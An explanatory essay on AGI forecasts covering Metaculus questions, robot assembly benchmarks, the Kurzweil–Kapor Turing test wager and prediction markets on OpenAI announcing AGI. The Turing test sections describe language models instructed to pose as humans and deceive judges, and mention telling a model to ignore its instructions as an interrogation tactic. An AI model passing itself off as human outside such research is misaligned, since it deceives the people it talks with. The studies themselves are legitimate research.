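The 1:8 scale Ferrari is about half a meter long. To build it, a robot has to understand the guide, then find, align and fasten each part without damaging what it has already built. As of late 2026, robots can do some of these steps in favorable conditions.

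*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, rates robots on a five-level scale. It puts the assembly of IKEA furniture at the lowest level, "early research stage", where robots have shown only fragments of the task. Its version of the task is close to Barnett's, since the robot must not have trained on the specific furniture model it builds. In the closest demonstration, a robot at Berkeley held the planks of a simple shelf in position while a person did all the screwing. Robots were better at inserting small objects such as keys, but they typically took three to five times as long as people and rarely showed that they could handle objects they hadn't trained on.

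Robots have since become better at building things they were trained to build. In *FurnitureVLA* (2026), from Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratories, a two-armed robot assembled a simple side table in 93% of trials. For *RoboTTT*, Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026) collected five hours of data on one ten-stage toy assembly that takes about five minutes. Their robot completed it in 2 of 10 trials, and none of the systems they compared it with finished. In simulation, *AlphaNIST* trained a robot by trial and error to assemble ten parts on a standard test board whose smallest parts measure 4 mm. But none of these robots worked from a manual to build something it had never seen.

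Systems that do have to follow a manual perform much worse. The benchmark *JARVIS* (2026) gives AI models a simulated robot arm and picture instructions for building LEGO structures. Nine models averaged 14.7 points out of 100, even with software tools made for the task. With those tools, Gemini 3 Pro scored 22 on the easy tasks, which use one to four bricks, and 10 on the hard ones, which use up to 29.

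The most recent test, *RoboBuilder* (Bhat, Uy and colleagues, 2026), used a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to control a simulated arm from written instructions. The model placed a part within 10 mm of the target in 48.2% of attempts and within 1 mm in 1.8%. Dimensioned drawings raised the 1 mm rate to 4.6%, and programming tools with a larger computing allowance raised it to 5.7%. The model also attempted 15 simple assemblies of two to nine steps, mostly furniture. It placed every part within 10 mm in only one assembly and every part within 2 mm in none, although it was given the order of assembly and a software tool joined the parts, so it didn't have to turn screws.

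The argument for faster progress is that new robot models need little teaching. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's GR00T 2 succeeded 71% of the time across 50 tasks after one demonstration of each, and 95% after five. It completed 40 of the 50 at least once without a demonstration. But these figures are NVIDIA's own, and assembling a kit with many different parts takes much longer than a typical single task.

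Longer assemblies are harder because errors accumulate. If the ten stages in Jiang and colleagues' test were independent, 2 successes in 10 would correspond to a success rate of about 85% per stage. If the Ferrari takes 200 steps, an illustrative figure, a robot would need to succeed at 99.65% of them to have an even chance of finishing. At 98%, about one attempt in 57 would succeed. A robot that notices and repairs its mistakes could finish with a lower success rate per step. Barnett's question also requires only a single demonstration, so a team could try many times and publish the run that worked.

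### The condition that sets the date

On the evidence above, robotic assembly will be the last condition met. The conversation condition may also be unmet, but someone could stage the conversation next month, whereas assembling the Ferrari requires better robots.

The requirement for a unified system also makes the question harder to settle. The robot in *RoboTTT* can't take a law exam, and the models that can take one put parts a centimeter out of place. Docca notes that AI agents can use GR00T 2's skills through a software interface, so a company could connect the two. But Barnett wanted to exclude systems "cobbled together" from specialized parts, so his committee might have to decide whether a language model directing a separate robot model counts as one system.

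Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* gives a rough check on the general AI forecast. Its median was August 13, 2030, four months after the latest median for general AI, but it had only 19 forecasters. It also requires a product on sale, while Barnett's question requires one demonstration. The page lists precision work at the millimeter scale with several components as a factor that would delay such robots.

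Anyone who gives Barnett's question a 50% chance by April 2030 should give at least the same chance to a robot building the car, or an accepted equivalent, by then, unless they expect a lenient ruling. In early 2026, the robot closest to doing this could hold planks.

### The median leaves and returns

The median forecast for Barnett's question was 2040 when the 2022 tournament described below stopped taking forecasts. More recent figures come from Metaculus and from copies of the page, including one in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

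| Date of reading | Community median | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5.1 |
| October 13, 2025 | October 2033 | 8.0 |
| October 30, 2025 | June 2033 | 7.6 |
| February 26, 2026 | April 2033 | 7.1 |
| March 15, 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 |
| December 6, 2026 | April 15, 2030 | 3.4 |

The median date moved back by three and a half years in about eight months, then returned almost exactly to where it started. But the two April 2030 medians reflect different views. In February 2025, forecasters put a 25% chance on the event happening before October 10, 2026, and a 75% chance on it happening before April 2038. Updating that forecast only on the fact that October 2026 had passed without a resolution would have moved its median to about 2033 or 2034. The December 2026 median was therefore three or four years earlier than the February 2025 forecast implied.

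The same reasoning explains only part of why the median moved later during 2025. Even if the February forecast had put a tenth of its probability on the following eight months, which is probably too high, the passage of time alone would have moved the median no later than late 2031. The rest of the shift to October 2033 must have another cause.

The change in wording is unlikely to explain the movement in the median. Dropping the 75% minimum made the criteria easier to meet, which should have moved the forecast earlier, but it can hardly have had much effect because MMLU was no longer the obstacle. The change was also already in place in February 2026, before most of the later fall in the median.

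New forecasters are a more plausible cause of the 2025 shift. The number of participants rose from 1,499 to about 1,800 between February and October, and Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight. Some existing users may also have read the robot condition more carefully. Disappointing AI progress is a weaker explanation, since Todd found that forecasters in that period mostly underestimated progress.

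News probably explains most of the return. The Metaculus page for December 2026 links to a November update by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which says in the title that an intelligence explosion now looks likely in 2027 after all. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research. Even if today's robots can't place a part to the millimeter, forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion have reason to predict an earlier date for the robot too, because they expect AI to solve the remaining problems.

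The page's list of "key factors" doesn't help test this explanation, because three of the labels are presumably backwards. The list marks reliable AI agents as delaying general AI, and a collapse in funding and a war between China and Taiwan as hastening it. As of March, 84 users had voted on the war factor.

### Too weak and too strict

Many people who quote the date leave out the four conditions. The question's title refers to a "general AI system", but the page's web address contains the words "date of artificial general intelligence". Longterm Wiki summarizes the question as a forecast of when AGI "will be achieved". It adds that the forecasts have moved earlier as AI has advanced, but the copy of the page below the summary gave September 2032, more than two years later than the median forecast in February 2025.

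Critics who do read the conditions disagree about what is wrong with them. Some think a system could meet all four and still fall far short of AGI. A Manifold user created a market on this, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, which stood at 76% with a handful of traders. The creator worried that a rigid model, unable to develop new abilities for itself, might qualify. Once Barnett's question resolves, the creator will decide whether it would be absurd to call the qualifying system AGI. That will depend on whether something fundamental stops the system from running a company, developing medicines or fighting a war, or whether it only lacks resources. If unsure, the creator may poll "a couple of AI safety researchers I like".

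The market therefore replaces Barnett's tests with one person's judgment, and traders can't collect until a question with a median forecast of 2030 has resolved. The market has so few traders that its 76% is weak evidence. The underlying objection is still strong, because the criteria don't require a system to learn a job, work for weeks without supervision or do original research.

Others object that the criteria could exclude a system that almost everyone would call general. Most definitions of AGI concern mental work, but a system that could do every job people do at a computer would still fail if it couldn't build the model car. Barnett may have wanted evidence that a system could act in the physical world, which is reasonable to ask of general intelligence. But someone who wants to know when AI could do office work learns little from a date that depends on progress in robotics.

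Both objections can be true, because the criteria leave out much of what makes a worker useful and include a manual skill that many people would not consider necessary. Whether the question resolves before or after AGI arrives, and by how much, depends on when robots gain that skill and when AI gains the missing abilities.

### The tournament of 2022

One large forecasting exercise reused Barnett's definition without the robot. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. Its question on "advanced AI" kept the two-hour Turing test, the exam and the programming problems, but replaced the model car with *Montezuma's Revenge*. Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, gives these medians:

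| Group | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 | 2035 to 2120 |
| All experts | 2046 | 2029 to 2097 |
| Experts on AI | 2046 | 2029 to 2100 |

The median Metaculus forecast at the time was 2040, for a question that still included the robot. The superforecasters gave a date 20 years later for what looks like an easier set of tests, so the choice of forecasters mattered more than the choice of criteria. Only nine of the experts who answered were specialists in AI. The groups also weren't independent of Metaculus, since one team's written reasoning cited Metaculus's dates for "human parity" and "AGI" and how fast those dates had moved.

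The tournament also produced some of the best evidence that these tests are weaker than AGI. The institute later surveyed participants about AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labor, or to transform the world as profoundly. Superforecasters gave a 13% chance of this by 2070, although those who had answered the question about the four tests thought it more likely than not that a system would pass them by 2060. The two groups only partly overlapped, and survey respondents got no reward for accuracy, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain easily. ChatGPT came out just as the survey began, which should have raised the later estimates if it had any effect.

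Four years on, the superforecasters' range looks much too late. They gave only a 5% chance of a system passing all four tests before 2035. AI systems have since passed the exam and probably the programming problems, and recent game results make *Montezuma's Revenge* look achievable. The long conversation is the main remaining uncertainty. The experts' range began in 2029, so a system that passed in 2027 or 2028 would be earlier than both groups' ranges. But nobody can score these forecasts until someone runs all four tests on one system.

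Experts' dates have not moved closer in the institute's more recent work. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, from June 2026, reports a median of 2050. That forecast is for when more than half of the institute's own panel will agree that AGI exists, so it doesn't depend on any test.

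## Wagers on a long Turing test

Barnett and Anthony each used a Turing test as one of four conditions. Other forecasts depend on the test alone, including a bet from 2002 that runs until the end of 2029. These look much easier to settle than questions that also involve an exam, an Atari game or a model car.

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in *Computing machinery and intelligence* (1950). He called it absurd to answer "Can machines think?" by polling people on what the words mean, and he replaced the question with a game. In the original version, a man and a woman answer an interrogator's questions and the man pretends to be the woman. Turing put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. He did not fix the length of the game or say who should judge it, so anyone who wants to bet on the test has to supply those rules. People often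 quote a limit of five minutes and a figure of 70%, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that these come from his separate prediction about machines around the year 2000.

### The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor

Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, predicted in *Bet 1* (2002) that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet against him. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

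*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat on a three-person committee, in person or through a substitute, and choose the third member together. The committee picks three judges and three human foils, who compete with the machine to seem human. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text message for two hours, for a total of 24 hours per trial. The machine and the foils may invent their life stories.

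The machine must meet two conditions to pass. At least two of the three judges must declare it human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the machine's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two foils.

Even a machine that imitates people perfectly could fail under these rules. If the judges ranked the four candidates at random and each judge called only the lowest-ranked one a machine, the perfect imitator would pass a trial about 56% of the time. A session has at least three trials, but the published rules don't specify how many the machine must pass. With three trials, the perfect imitator would win 92% of the time if it had to pass only one, and 18% of the time if it had to pass all three. The committee still has to write the detailed procedures, so it can presumably decide this, and its choice could matter more than several years of AI progress.

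### Two questions built on the same idea

In July 2022, Barnett wrote a stricter version for Metaculus, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?*, and presented it as a clearer definition of AGI than one already in use. "Informed" means the judges and foils have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means the judges try hard to identify the machine and the foils try hard to prove they are human.

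Manifold's *AGI When?* resolves to the year in which a system exists that could pass a high-quality, adversarial Turing test. It refers readers to both Barnett's question and the wager for "proposed testing criteria". A note on the page says the criteria are "still in draft form".

| | The 2002 wager | Metaculus's long test | Manifold's *AGI When?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Two hours per candidate, text only | At least two consecutive hours, in any medium that allows language | Not fixed |
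| Judges | Three people chosen by the committee | Experts on current AI | Not fixed |
| Human foils | Three people unknown to the judges | Experts on current AI | Not fixed |
| Pass mark | Two of three judges fooled, and a median rank at least equal to two foils' | At least half the judges rate the AI more human than at least 20% of the foils | Ability to pass a high-quality test |
| Basis for the ruling | The judges' votes | A credible published document, as Metaculus's administrators see it | Manifold's judgment |

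Barnett's judges are harder to fool, but his pass mark is lower. With five human foils, a machine that imitates people perfectly has a five-in-six chance of seeming more human than at least one of them to any one judge, so it would nearly always pass.

Forecasts for the three differ widely. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Kurzweil's side of the bet an 85% chance on Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (2020). Their median for the stricter test was May 10, 2029, which implies only a little over a 50% chance by the end of that year. The requirement for experts explains some of the gap, as does the schedule: the wager's rules provide for a final session in 2029, while nobody has promised to run Barnett's test. A Manifold market, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, stood at 60% in July 2025 and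 pays only if the Long Now Foundation announces the result.

The median for the strict test hardly moved during 2025. In February the Metaculus median was February 7, 2029, only three months earlier than the October figure. The headline year on *AGI When?* moved much further, from 2031 in Manifold's copy from April 2025 to 2032 in December, 2038 in March 2026 and 2046 in a later copy.

That last number is weak evidence about AI. The market's description says it is meant to find the traders' median, but the headline is a mean. One trader noticed that the page showed 2031 when 62% of the probability lay in 2025 to 2029, which would put the median in 2029 or earlier. Traders also treat 2049, the market's last year, as "2049 or later", so doubts about whether the market will ever resolve Yes add to the probability on that year. If the rest of the probability centered on 2030, a mean of 2046 would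 require about 84% on 2049. Few people who follow AI would defend this as a forecast of when a machine could hold a conversation. More likely, traders doubt that anyone will settle the question, or a few trades moved a thin market.

### GPT-4.5 and the five-minute game

The best-known evidence that AI can pass a Turing test came out in March 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published an extended version in 2026. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid participants from the research site Prolific. Each person played four rounds as the interrogator and four as a human witness. The interrogator saw two chats side by side, one with a person and one with an AI, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person. The software delayed the AI's replies so that it didn't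 seem to type too fast.

GPT-4.5 was the strongest of the four AI systems. When the researchers told it to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, interrogators chose it as the human in 73% of games. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B got 56% with the same instructions. When the researchers told the models only to convince the interrogator that they were human, GPT-4.5 got 36% and LLaMa got 38%. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, got 23%, so the interrogators could usually recognize a bad imitation.

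Some traders on *AGI When?* treated the result as strong evidence for an early date. Another trader, who had taken part in the experiment, objected that judges should never do worse than chance, since picking at random would make them right half the time. The result still stands, because the judges found the machine more convincing than the person, but the objection suggests that they relied on poor cues. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

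The study could not settle the wager or Barnett's question, because both require two-hour interviews. At the median length of 4.2 minutes, the 1,023 games add up to about 72 hours, as much interviewing as the wager's rules require to test one machine in a three-trial session. The judges weren't experts and received no bonus for being right. *AGI When?* doesn't set an interview length, so Manifold could in theory have accepted the result, but traders understood a "high quality" test to mean hours of questioning by experts.

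### Longer games and better judges

Jones and Bergen then ran a 15-minute version with 205 people. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, and LLaMa again got 56%. Tripling the time did not help people identify the machine, though 15 minutes is still only an eighth of a two-hour interview.

Running the test in Finnish did not help judges either. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games, in which judges were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. The sample is small, however, so judges might still be able to identify the machine in as many as two thirds of games.

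The quality of the judges may matter more than the length of the interview. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could pick out the human in 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games. GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, was right 89% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 78% and GPT-5.5 76%. The people who had played the games were right in 55% of these pairs, so the transcripts contained signs of a machine that people missed. The newer models may have had an advantage, since their training data could include text from the older models they were judging. Their accuracy fell below 60% against the models with a persona.

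On a plain reading of the wager's rules, nobody on its panel could use such a tool. The rules define a human as someone whose intelligence has not been enhanced by any machine, including an external computer, and require judges to be human in this sense. Barnett's criteria have no such definition, so a judge under them might be able to paste the conversation into a detector, unless the organizers forbid it.

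Some people argue that only expert judges count. *The Diligent Turing Test*, a LessWrong post, imagines a world in which only researchers may use language models, and argues that a machine that fools everyone except the researchers has not passed. Jones and Bergen found no sign that people who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more, were better judges. But participants reported their own knowledge, and such knowledge is a long way from having studied how these systems fail. Jones and Bergen suggest trying expert judges and tests of an hour or more.

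### Why a capable system might never pass

The most basic obstacle is that somebody must stage the test. A trader on *AGI When?* asked when the tests would take place and whether any committee ran them regularly, and another answered that no tests seemed to be planned. Under the wager's rules, anyone who calls for a session before the last one must provide or raise the money for it. The Long Now Foundation can also refuse to hold more than two early sessions. A machine that could have passed in 2026 may therefore go untested until 2029, when its successor would take the test instead. One trader thought the most likely way to settle any of these questions was for Kurzweil or Kapor to concede.

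Developers also train their models to say that they are AI. A trader argued that no company would teach a model to lie as much as the test demands, so Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the rules. Experiments have weakened this objection. A page of instructions was enough to make GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 play a person, even though in 19% of the five-minute games the interrogator asked outright whether the other party was human. Kurzweil can also choose the machine for a session, so he could retrain a model with public weights, such as LLaMa, for the purpose. No one has yet tested whether a model would keep up the act for two hours against judges who know how to make it slip.

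The hardest obstacle to remove is that a machine can give itself away by knowing too much, as in Steve Worswick's remark about the population of Norway. It also has to hide its speed and its flawless prose. In the five-minute games, some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who judged a witness to be human because the witness didn't know something. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making the mistakes a person would make. AI progress doesn't automatically help with this, because the machine has to hide each new ability too.

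### Kapor's case

Kapor's essay *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) suggests that a win on these grounds would fit the spirit of the bet, although one trader recalled a suggestion that he would violate it if he won because the machine was not "dumb enough". Kapor wrote that he could imagine a machine with a perfect SAT score, or one that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and that neither would show it could impersonate a person. He also expected that a machine fed a whole library would become a kind of savant, which a judge would recognize as easily as a human one. He bet that exact imitation would be hard, so a judge who unmasks a machine because it knows too much has found the kind of difference he had in mind.

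Kurzweil's *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002) accepts much of this. He wrote that a machine would have to exceed human intelligence to pass, because an invented life is harder to defend than a real one. Both men agreed from the start that the test demands more than human-level intelligence, but they disagreed about whether a machine would pass in time.

Kapor's reasons have held up less well than his reading of the bet. He thought that people learn mainly from experience, that most of this knowledge never gets written down, and that a judge could therefore expose a machine trained on books by asking about bodies, senses and feelings. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective their interrogators tried, probably because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Talking nonsense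 or telling the model to ignore its instructions worked better. If Kapor wins in 2029, it may well be for reasons he did not give, although these were short games with amateur judges, and a patient expert might still find the gap he described.

### What a ruling in 2029 could show

If Kurzweil wins, a machine will have talked with three suspicious people for two hours each, on any subject they liked, and convinced at least two of them that it was human. That would be good evidence of broad conversational ability but weaker evidence of general ability, because the machine chooses whom to imitate. GPT-4.5 did well as a shy 19-year-old, who wouldn't be expected to prove a theorem or plan a factory. A machine can also avoid a hard question by saying it has no idea, as many people would.

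Forecasters on Metaculus seem to see passing such a test as a step short of AGI. The 41 people who answered a related question expected AGI to arrive about 1.3 years after a machine wins the kind of silver medal that the Loebner Prize once offered.

A win for Kapor would be harder to interpret. It could mean that no machine can keep up a human conversation for two hours, that the best developers refused to let their models pose as people, or that a machine lost through bad luck or because it was too quick and knew too much. Only the first explanation would count against the arrival of AGI, and a system that does most office work could lose for any of the others. Under the wager's published rules, the judges give a verdict and a ranking but not their reasons, which Jones and Bergen did collect. Unless the committee collects them too, readers won't know whether a losing machine showed too little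 ability or too much.

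## Markets on a company announcing AGI

Some prediction markets pay if a company announces that it has AGI. Unlike bets on a long Turing test, they don't depend on somebody staging a test. Whoever settles them only has to read the company's statement, and traders don't need to agree on a definition of AGI because the company applies its own.

It makes some sense to let a company's announcement settle the question. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and the company's researchers can try out models that outsiders have never seen. An announcement can also be dated, even if the arrival of AGI can't. In September 2026, OpenAI's president came close enough to announcing AGI that the exact wording of the markets' rules began to matter.

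### Three versions of the rule

Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI resolves Yes if OpenAI or an official representative announces by December 31, 2026 that the company has created an AGI. The primary source is official information from OpenAI, but the rules also allow a "consensus of credible reporting". They include no procedure for cases where the press and the company disagree. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, a page that tracks contracts on several platforms, describes this arrangement as multiple sources with no tie-break.

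Kalshi's market on OpenAI resolves Yes if OpenAI announces by the deadline that "they have attained AGI". This one-sentence rule appears in *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a listing in Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that offers Kalshi's contracts. The market has separate contracts for 2027, 2028 and 2030. OpenAI is the only source, so a newspaper headline can't settle it.

Kalshi's market on all companies has much more precise rules, which Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* describes. The announcement must be official and explicitly state that the company has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-like", "AGI-level", "near-AGI" and "toward AGI" don't qualify by themselves. Kalshi can verify the announcement using the company itself, the US securities regulator's filings database or any of 19 news organizations as a source.

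A private firm qualifies, even if it is not a leading AI laboratory, as long as its existence is verifiable and at least two of the listed business news sources have covered its financing or profile. The rules do not require anyone else to believe the announcement, so a start-up that has some investors and wants publicity could settle the market on its own.

Suppose OpenAI published a blog post describing a new model as "an AGI-level system for office work". Kalshi's rule for all companies would exclude that phrase, but its rule for OpenAI has no list of exclusions, so the staff might accept the post. Kalshi could therefore resolve its OpenAI market to Yes and its market covering every company to No. On Polymarket, the answer would depend on what voters thought "created an AGI" meant.

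### Who decides what counts

Kalshi's staff know the contract, but leaving rulings to them makes traders depend on how the exchange interprets its own wording.

Polymarket's contracts are programs on a blockchain, and they get their answers from an oracle, a service that supplies facts from outside. The oracle, run by a project called UMA, is "optimistic", which means that it accepts a proposed answer unless somebody objects. The process usually goes like this:

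1. A proposer from an approved list posts an answer and a deposit.
2. Anyone who disagrees has a short period, typically two hours, to post a matching deposit and dispute it. If nobody does, the answer stands.
3. After a dispute, the process starts again with a new proposal. If somebody disputes that too, holders of UMA's token vote.

Each vote counts in proportion to the tokens the voter has locked up, and those who vote against the final result lose a small part of their tokens. The penalty discourages careless voting, but it also gives voters a reason to choose the answer they expect others to choose, even if they think the evidence supports a different one.

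Some of the hardest rulings have depended on the meaning of one ordinary word. For the market on Venezuela in January 2026, the word was "invade". In the summer of 2025, traders bet more than $100 million on a Polymarket contract about whether Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, would wear a suit before July. He appeared at a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which many news outlets called a suit, but token holders voted to settle the question as No. Like Polymarket's AGI contract, this one relied on a consensus of credible reporting, and "AGI" is a much less clear term than "suit".

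### What traders expected before September

Around the end of 2025, The Information reported that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year. The table shows prices from the spring and early summer of 2026.

| Market | Time of reading | Deadline | Price of Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, OpenAI | Early June 2026 | End of 2026 | 12% |
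| Kalshi, OpenAI | April 2026 | Before 2027 | 15% |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | April 2026 | Before 2028 | 26% |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | April 2026 | Before 2030 | 44% |
| Kalshi, any company | June 2026 | Before 2029 | 64% |
| Kalshi, any company | June 2026 | Before 2030 | 71% |
| Kalshi, any company | June 2026 | Before 2031 | 73% |

Polymarket's price hardly moved from 12% in the first five months of 2026, even though less time remained for an announcement. A 12% chance spread over a year is about 1.1% a month, but spread over the seven months left at the start of June it is about 1.8%. Traders had therefore come to see an announcement in any given month as more likely.

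The market was small. By mid-June, 504 traders had exchanged about $78,000 on it, and roughly $9,000 was available to trade against, so one person could have moved the price. The previous year's version drew $358,000 from about 1,000 traders, and No cost 99.9 cents in its last trades.

The prices for all companies rise quickly over the early deadlines and then almost level off. At face value, they imply about a 34% chance per year of an announcement up to the end of 2028. If none has come by then, the chance is 19% for 2029 and 7% for 2030. This decline would be strange if traders were forecasting what AI can do, since AI should be more capable in 2030 than in 2027. It would make more sense if they expected companies to lose interest in the term "AGI".

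The discount on long contracts probably explains much of the decline. If traders want a 4% annual return for tying up their money, the corrected chances are about 39%, 37% and 30%, a much gentler decline. This correction is probably too large, since a Yes share pays soon after an announcement and its owner may not have to wait for the deadline.

### Three executives in one week

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, after delaying it for additional safety tests. The company had trained it on more than 100,000 specialized chips. Astra can operate ordinary software as a person does, by looking at the screen and using the controls, which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, considered especially important.

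At a briefing for reporters, Brockman said people might look back in a couple of years and conclude that AGI was created "about this time", adding that "it might be about this model". Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

A reporter also asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. According to an account from the technology site The New Stack, quoted in Siegler (2026), *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached to it and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", without answering yes or no. He closed the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era."

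*An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026) appeared the next day but was recorded before the release. In it, Brockman went further, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." But he also said that most people's threshold might fall at the previous model, at Astra or at the next one. In another interview, summarized by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, he described AGI as a gradual process rather than a sudden event.

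Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, as Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports. By September 7, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had written on social media that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI and sells the chips that most companies use to train such models, so Huang had a commercial reason to welcome the news.

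### Reading the rules against the words

| Statement | Kalshi, any company | Kalshi, OpenAI | Polymarket, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman: "Welcome to the AGI era" | No, because it doesn't state that OpenAI achieved AGI | Probably No | Probably No |
| Brockman: "For me personally, I do think we're there" | No, because it is a personal opinion | Probably No | The best case for Yes, but still weak |
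| Altman: AGI is a poorly defined term | No | No | No |
| Huang: "AGI has arrived" | No, because Nvidia doesn't claim to have achieved it | No, because he doesn't speak for OpenAI | No, except as a detail in press reports |

Kalshi's market on all companies is the easiest to judge. Its list of excluded phrases doesn't include "AGI era," but a statement counts only if it claims that the company achieved AGI. Huang's company would qualify, but he was praising another company's product.

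To settle Kalshi's OpenAI contract, someone has to decide when the president's remarks count as the company's. The briefing looks official because OpenAI organized it for reporters, but his use of "personally" and his answer to the reporter suggest that he was speaking for himself. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company says Astra "likely marks the onset" of AGI. Even if Kalshi's staff accepted that as OpenAI's position, "likely" makes it weaker than an announcement that OpenAI has attained AGI.

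Polymarket's rule gives holders of Yes shares a stronger case. Brockman is plainly an official representative, and he used the contract's own verb when he talked about when AGI was "created". A trader could also quote to the voters the headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. But a consensus of credible reporting has to be about an announcement, and reporters described what they had heard differently. Fried wrote of a personal belief, Franzen of a likely onset, and Siegler of a "yes-ish" answer. On a straightforward reading, this contract should not pay Yes for that week's statements either, although a vote could go the other way.

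If Brockman had formally answered the reporter's question by saying "OpenAI has achieved AGI", he would have met the main condition of all three rules without any change to Astra itself.

All the prices in the table predate the release, so they don't show how traders reacted to Brockman's words. Nothing published about these markets records a ruling on them. If no Yes ruling comes before the end of 2026, Polymarket's contract and Kalshi's shortest one on OpenAI will resolve No. Kalshi's longer contracts can still resolve Yes if a company makes a plainer statement later.

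### Astra against the proposed tests

Neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) tries to fill that gap. The society, which has an academic conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. These include:

- Turing's imitation game;
- the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it;
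- the Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- the Employment Test, in which machines must be able to do the jobs that people do for pay;
- ten varied tasks that the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed, with success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

Marcus cited his ten tasks in his reply to Huang.

Astra's results were strong but varied widely. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through typed commands. Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in one of its two configurations, though ARC Prize warned against taking this as proof of AGI. Several of the older tests had no result for Astra. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the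 society could only point to evidence from earlier GPT models.

In the same days, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. Independent scrutiny of the proof was not finished when the society wrote. The society notes that Astra can't necessarily do everything that several systems can do together. Anthony's requirement of a single, unified system raised the same issue. The announcement markets don't address it, since OpenAI could base an announcement on a model that nobody outside the company has used.

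Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but Brockman could still be right too, because a system could fail at something a child finds easy and still do most paid office work. Walsh was asking whether Astra matched all human mental abilities, while OpenAI's charter is about economically valuable work.

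Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the definition itself. She argued that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, institutions and regulation, and that the definition neglects things such as care and ethical judgment. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asked which humans, at what, and with what tools. She did not believe that Astra had achieved AGI, because she thought no definition was stable enough to support such a judgment. If she is right, no company could have solid grounds for announcing AGI either. The markets could still settle, because they depend on whether a company makes the announcement, not on whether the announcement is justified.

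### What the price of an announcement measures

The main advantage of these markets is that the evidence is easy to check. Nobody has to hire judges, build a model Ferrari or find a robot. Once a company makes a plain announcement, a ruling could follow within days. Even comparing Brockman's hints with the rules takes only an afternoon, far less work than finding out whether a model trained on more than nine SAT exams.

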